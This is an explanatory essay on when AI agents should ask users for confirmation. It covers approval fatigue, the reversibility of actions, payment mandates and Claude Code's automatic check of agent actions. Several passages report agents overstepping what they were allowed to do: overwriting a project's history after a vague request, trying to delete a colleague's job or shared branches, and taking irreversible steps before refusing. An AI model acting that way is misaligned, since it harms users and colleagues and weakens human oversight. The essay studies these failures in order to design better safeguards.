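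A useful read-back therefore describes the action the agent will take, including any details it filled in itself. This matters more for agents than for pilots, because controllers usually specify the heading and altitude, while shoppers rarely specify every detail of an order. An agent that guessed a brand or an address has to reveal the guess when it reads back the cart.

Ordinary software should write the read-back from the same data that it will send to the shop. If a language model writes it from memory, the summary can be wrong when the cart is right, as with Operator's total for the eggs, or right when the cart is wrong. Similarly, Cardosi and colleagues describe a pilot who read back the correct radio frequency and then dialled the wrong one.

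Controllers can now send some instructions as text. Lennertz and colleagues explain that this prevents mishearing, and that some aircraft can load the instruction directly, so the pilot doesn't have to re-enter it. Similarly, an AI system avoids re-entry errors when it places an order using exactly the data the user approved. Controllers can still send the wrong instruction, and pilots can still misread a message.

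A second program could catch the extra potatoes by comparing the cart with the quantity in the message. It couldn't catch the old address unless it had access to something that mentioned the move. Neither the program nor the read-back would help if the user had forgotten that one of the guests is vegetarian. Somebody would have to ask, as with the missing background in Joffe and colleagues' simulated calls.

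### When the user misses the mistake

Controllers are trained to check read-backs and do so all day, yet they missed about a third of the errors in the FAA counts. Cardosi and colleagues attribute some errors to expectation: "We are predisposed to hear what we expect to hear." They add that tapes are a poor way to measure this effect. Similarly, a shopper who expects potatoes in the cart may see potatoes without noticing the weight. Matt Smith's cart held 72 eggs he didn't want when he paid for his groceries.

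Helmke and colleagues cite studies in which controllers detected 90% of errors between airports, 63% in towers and 50% in approach control, and suggest that controllers miss more when radio traffic is heavier. A user who has to read dozens of messages from an agent each day could also miss errors, as people do with other frequent software prompts.

The benefit of a read-back depends on the chance that it contains a mistake and the user catches it. Suppose 2% of orders contain a mistake the agent doesn't suspect, a wrong order causes a loss of 50, and reading a short message causes a loss of 0.3, as in the earlier example of the suspended booking. If users catch two thirds of the mistakes, a read-back saves 0.02 × 0.67 × 50 = 0.67 on average, about twice the loss from reading it. If they catch only 30%, the share of wrong numbers that controllers corrected in Prinzo and colleagues' 2006 study,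 it saves 0.3 and breaks even. If a mistake causes a loss of only 2, such as the wrong brand of rice, the read-back isn't worth the user's time even if they catch every mistake.

The read-back also has to be short enough for the user to check. A weekly order of 40 items is far longer than the three topics that Prinzo and colleagues recommend for a radio message. The agent could show the total and the delivery address first, then the items that differ from the last order. A fixed rule should determine what the agent shows, because if it highlighted only the items it had marked as uncertain, the user wouldn't see its mistakes in the others.

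The system also needs a rule for when the user doesn't reply. Treating silence as acceptance, as the aviation analysts did, saves the user a reply, but it fails if nobody saw or heard the message, as may have happened with the Echo in Portland. That risk is acceptable for a grocery order the user can cancel until Saturday night. A bank transfer should wait until the user confirms the details, as the nurse waits for the physician's "Correct" in AHRQ's example.

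## Asking for confirmation according to stakes and reversibility

Most of an agent's actions are far less serious than a bank transfer, and people who have to confirm every action soon stop reading the requests. Like a read-back, a confirmation request can expose a mistake the agent doesn't suspect, but it prevents harm only if the user notices the mistake.

### Allowing for inattention

The ask-or-act rule needs the same allowance for missed mistakes as the read-back calculation. If v is the chance that a user who is shown a wrong action catches the error, the agent should prompt when

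(1 − p) × v × L > c

Because the agent may be confident but wrong in a particular case, p is best taken as the share of actions of that kind it usually gets right.

Suppose an agent gets 98% of its orders right, a wrong order causes a loss of 50, and answering a confirmation prompt counts as a loss of 0.5. If the user catches every error, prompting prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1 per order, twice the loss from answering the prompt. If the user catches 13.6% of errors, as paid testers did in a study by Anthropic, prompting prevents an average loss of only 0.136, so the agent should place the order without a prompt and rely on some other safeguard. Prompting breaks even when the user catches half of the errors.

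The usefulness of a confirmation prompt also depends on how many prompts the user has already seen. A prompt that is barely worthwhile on its own can do harm by making the user less attentive to the next one.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and they accepted 93% of the requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

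A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading the prompts, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of them if 97% of the commands were safe. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands probably were safe. The figure for plans shows that people do refuse proposals when they have a view about them, but a plan covers a whole task and comes up less often, and a user may reject one just to change a detail.

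Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

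Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it let through, so using both would have blocked 943.

The table applies the extended rule to these catch rates, with p = 0.98 and c = 0.5 as before.

| Chance that the user catches the error | Smallest loss that justifies a prompt |
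|---|---|
| 100% | 25 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 17% (early in a session) | 147 |
| 5% (after 50 prompts) | 500 |

The same method gives an estimate of the burden of trivial prompts. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of wrongly deleting a customer database, a loss of 5,000. Asking before the deletion reduces the expected loss by 0.02 × 0.17 × 5,000 = 17 early in the session, but by only 5 after 50 prompts about temporary files. Each trivial prompt therefore adds 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24 to the expected loss, on top of the 0.5 it takes to answer. This assumes that the prompts caused the whole decline, but testers late in a session had also been working longer, and tiredness would lower v even with fewer prompts.

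Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits if customers let Claude work longer without stopping. The testers worked in a mock environment where mistakes could not damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. The dangerous commands were also easy to recognise as dangerous. An earlier version of the automatic check missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

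Anthropic's data from real use points in the same direction. Anthropic had a model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

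Many users had already switched the prompts off, which made v zero for them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode without checks.

### Grading actions

If a system must limit its confirmation prompts, it needs a way to choose which actions require one. The loss from a wrong action depends on how hard the action is to undo, how long the mistake is likely to go unnoticed, and whether it affects anyone else.

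In the restaurant booking example from the basic rule, the loss from a wrong cancellation depends on how quickly the user notices it. The restaurant will reinstate the table for a fee of 2 within the hour, and after that the loss is 50. If the user has a 90% chance of seeing the agent's message in time, the expected loss from a wrong cancellation is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8. The agent was 80% sure which booking the user meant, so cancelling without asking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 6.8 = 1.36, compared with a loss of 1 from asking. The agent should cancel first and report afterwards only if the user is at least about 94% likely to see the message within the hour.

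A mistake that involves other people is harder to undo because the agent can't reverse what they have learned or done. Deleting a message from a chat doesn't make its readers forget it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses this point in sorting agents' actions into five classes. The examples in the table are mostly everyday versions of the paper's.

| Class | What defines it | Example | Suggested policy |
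|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
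| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action reveals something or destroys it for good | Emailing a client | Never act without explicit approval |

The classes cover only how far an action can be undone, and Waghmare and Sufi stress that severity is a separate matter. For example, posting a birthday greeting to the wrong group is irreversible but trivial. The table alone would call for confirmation before both posting the greeting and leaking a contract, whereas the extended rule would not call for it before posting the greeting because L is small.

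Grading confirmation by stakes doesn't automatically reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counted 1,904 points at which the agent would have had to ask, about 1.6 per run. Requiring confirmation for every action except reading would have produced 1,895 prompts, and requiring it only for severe actions would have produced 1,087. The reduction comes from setting a high threshold. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so asking only before those would mean about one prompt per 125 calls.

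### Why an undo can fail

Some actions that look reversible are not. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file after saving a copy, then simulated a colleague changing a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. Merging the two sets of changes instead kept the colleague's paragraph. When the colleague had edited the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

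Similar problems arose with other tools:

- Git, a program that records successive versions of files, has a standard command for undoing the latest saved change. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's change from the record and left the agent's in place.
- Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started.
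- Reopening a closed browser tab brought back text typed into a simple box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered text from an unsaved rich-text editor.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the cases can't show how often an undo fails in ordinary use. They do show that a reversible action can become irreversible after the agent has taken it. The edit could be undone until the colleague opened the file, so an agent that promised "I can undo this" would have been right at the time.

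A missing record can make an action hard to undo. In tests, OpenAI's browser agent Operator twice removed labels from a whole batch of emails by mistake. Labels are easy to put back, but only if someone knows which emails had them. The *Operator System Card* (2025) lists both mistakes among the errors that were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe.

### Whether agents can judge reversibility

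An agent that could tell which of its actions were irreversible could apply such a scheme by itself. The limited evidence on whether agents can do this is not very encouraging. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act, including cases where the reason emerges only after they have started using their tools. Some agents took an irreversible action before announcing that they were refusing, so they may have recognised the problem, but too late to prevent the action.

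Judging a tool from its description is also error-prone. For Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an AI system proposed classes for many of the tools they reviewed. It proposed "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option to write the output to a named file. Sufi approved ratings for 148 tools, mostly in batches from the AI's proposals. Only 75 matched the draft list, which had also been written with AI help, and 67 of the rest were in a higher class than in the draft. Much of the disagreement was about what to count, such as whether a change that incidentally notifies someone has revealed anything. Since one co-author did the rating and saw the AI's suggestions, the match rate doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that two careful developers could grade the same tool differently.

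The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets toolmakers attach labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" to their tools. It has no label for actions that can be compensated for at a known cost. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes, the results differed from their draft list for 118 of 481 tools.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines the classes formally. An action is reversible if a second action returns the world to exactly its previous state, and irreversible if no later action can compensate for it or doing so would take prohibitive resources. The theory derives a task's mix of action classes from the agent's tools before the work starts. This is a useful first estimate, but the experiments with files and browser tabs show that the same tool can belong to different classes depending on what other people do and how a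 web page stores its text.

The automatic check in Claude Code has a different weakness. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions it let through and found that in most cases the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, the check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

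### Confirmation rules in current products

OpenAI graded the actions of its Operator agent by how severe the possible harm was and how easily someone could reverse it. The agent had to ask before steps such as making a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event, and it refused to make bank transfers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), users also had to type in passwords and payment details themselves and watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email. The agent paused if the user stopped paying attention to the page, according to the OpenAI system card.

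The programmer Simon Willison, in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes OpenAI's instructions to the model, which a researcher had extracted. The instructions required the model to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. This limits the number of prompts and lets the user confirm at the last point where they can still cancel without consequences.

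OpenAI measured the need for confirmation by running Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five included the two batches of email labels, an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. The reminder would be very easy to correct, but it is dangerous because the user may not notice the mistake in time.

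In a test of 607 tasks, Operator with its safeguards on asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. A reduction that large requires users to catch nearly every error they are shown. If they caught only 13.6%, confirmations would prevent about one mistake in eight (0.92 × 0.136). Users probably catch more than that in purchases and emails, since a wrong recipient is easier to spot than a dangerous shell command, but OpenAI measured only how often the agent asked.

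ChatGPT Agent, Operator's successor, was better at asking for confirmation before the most serious actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages in tests. Its overall rate was 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. Asking more often when the stakes are higher fits the extended rule better than asking 95% of the time for every kind of action would.

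Standing permissions weaken all such rules. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to its Codex agent, explains that Codex asks before it first uses an app, but stops asking if the user chooses "Always allow". Such a permission covers an app's irreversible actions as well as its harmless ones, as Matt Robb found when Muse invited a buyer to his home.

A separate system called Sentinel decides when Muse asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). When Muse launched in the UK in November 2026, Meta said that users had to approve each purchase separately, even from a shop they had already connected with a saved card. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out that a user could still approve a wrong order, because a pair of shoes in the wrong size has a plausible total. The user has to check the item, the seller and the delivery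 date before approving the order.

### Limits that don't depend on attention

A spending limit reduces L instead of relying on v. For shops that don't accept its own wallet, Stripe, the payments company, gives Muse a single-use virtual card restricted to the purchase the user approved. Muse can't use that card for a second order, even if the user isn't watching. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* similarly recommends giving the agent a separate bank account with a small balance, which anyone can set up.

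Free returns also reduce L. Meta (2026) says that eligible purchases through Stripe's wallet come with free returns. If a free return reduces the loss from a wrong order from 50 to 10, an agent that is right 98% of the time has an expected loss of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so it should buy without asking even if the user would catch every error when asked. The user still has to notice the wrong order and send it back.

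Neither measure protects against non-financial losses. A $30 limit would have kept Operator from spending $31.43 on eggs, but it would not have stopped Muse from giving out Robb's address.

### Signed purchase records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, is a set of technical rules for recording what a user authorised an agent to buy. The records, called mandates, carry a digital signature that makes any later change detectable.

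The first version of the AP2 specification has two procedures for shopping. If the user is present, the shop signs the final basket to guarantee the items and price, and the user then approves it on their own device. If the user will be away, the agent has to repeat back its understanding of the request, and the user confirms it with a fingerprint or similar check. The confirmed text is signed and sent to the shop.

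The specification gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets for up to $1,000, as close to the stage as possible, as soon as they go on sale. If three kinds of seat fit this description, the shop can require the user to come back and choose, or it can sell the cheapest of the three. If it requires a choice, it asks the clarifying question that the agent failed to ask. The protocol leaves the decision to the shop, which has to weigh the risk of returns against the risk of losing the sale, and the user might weigh these risks differently.

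AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* tightens the procedure when the user is absent. The user signs a set of constraints, and the shop must use ordinary code, not a language model, to check that the final order meets every one. A language model can't control the screen where the user approves the mandate either. An agent may not reuse a permission for a second order unless the first was rejected, and the permission should expire as soon as the task allows.

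Such checks can strictly enforce only what the user specified. If the constraints are "running shoes, under £80", a pair in the wrong size passes. A clarifying question before the user signs would be more useful than a confirmation request afterwards, because the user's answer becomes a constraint that software can enforce.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

When an AI agent buys the wrong thing, the user bears the loss in most cases. Kiplinger explains that banks treat an agent like someone the customer has given a card to, so the payment counts as authorised even if the agent chose wrongly. *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), from the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that there is generally no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

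In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects customer disputes over an agent's purchases to begin with whether the agent stayed within its authority. That authority can be implied. For example, someone who tells an agent to place their regular grocery order every Sunday has left it some discretion over details. The more a request leaves out, the harder it is for the user to show that the agent exceeded its authority.

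A signed record can help the user or count against them. The AP2 specification gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the basket, the main evidence in a dispute is a mandate signed by the user that lists the blue shoes. If the agent bought them while the user was away, the evidence is the mismatch between the order and the signed request. The specification offers this as a guide and leaves liability to the payment networks. Matt Smith, who paid for a cart containing 72 unwanted eggs, would be in the first, weaker position. People who approve prompts without reading them may therefore lose their claim to a refund.

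The records of an agent's purchase may also be split among companies. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, but nothing links these records. If the user gave the agent permission to use the shop weeks earlier, that permission may still work at the checkout. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

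American Express has promised to cover some of these losses. According to Fortune (2026), the company expects agents to improve and customers who trust them to buy more on its network. Kiplinger describes it as the only card company with such protection, though American Express' *The next generation of commerce* presents it as a future benefit for holders of eligible US cards. A claim qualifies only if the agent is registered with the company and has sent it a record of what the customer approved, and the customer has first tried to return the item. The company may reject claims where the request was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The cover is therefore weakest for the vague requests that agents are most likely to misread. An agent that asked "What matters most to you, price or battery life?" would get its user a better product and make the request specific enough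 to be covered.

### Whether automatic checks take away the user's say

When an automatic check replaces prompts, a program decides which actions a person gets to consider. Critics can object that this removes the user's control when it matters, and that the check is itself guessing what the user wants. Anthropic partly concedes the point, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully and recommending that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

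The reply is that people's say is mostly nominal if they exercise it 13.6% of the time, and that they can use it better elsewhere. They reject 39% of plans, so they do seem to exert control when reviewing a plan. They can also set rules in advance. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the user's own rules before the automatic check, except for permissions broad enough to allow almost any command. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally.

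When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. This is workable because the check rarely blocks harmless actions. It wrongly stopped about 40 (0.4%) of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees.

Several of the actions the check is meant to stop happen because the agent didn't ask what the user meant. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing system and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In another, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting copies of the project's code on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The check blocks both actions because the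 user never named the target. Blocking is cruder than asking a clarifying question, but it prevents the loss and gives the agent a second chance to ask.

The reply is weaker for shopping than for programming. Anthropic's testers and its automatic check were both looking for commands that are dangerous whoever runs them. A program can learn to recognise those, but it can't tell that a size 8 shoe is wrong if the user never gave a size. An agent still needs to ask the user before placing an order that can't be returned, and the user is more likely to answer carefully if the agent has asked about fewer returnable orders.
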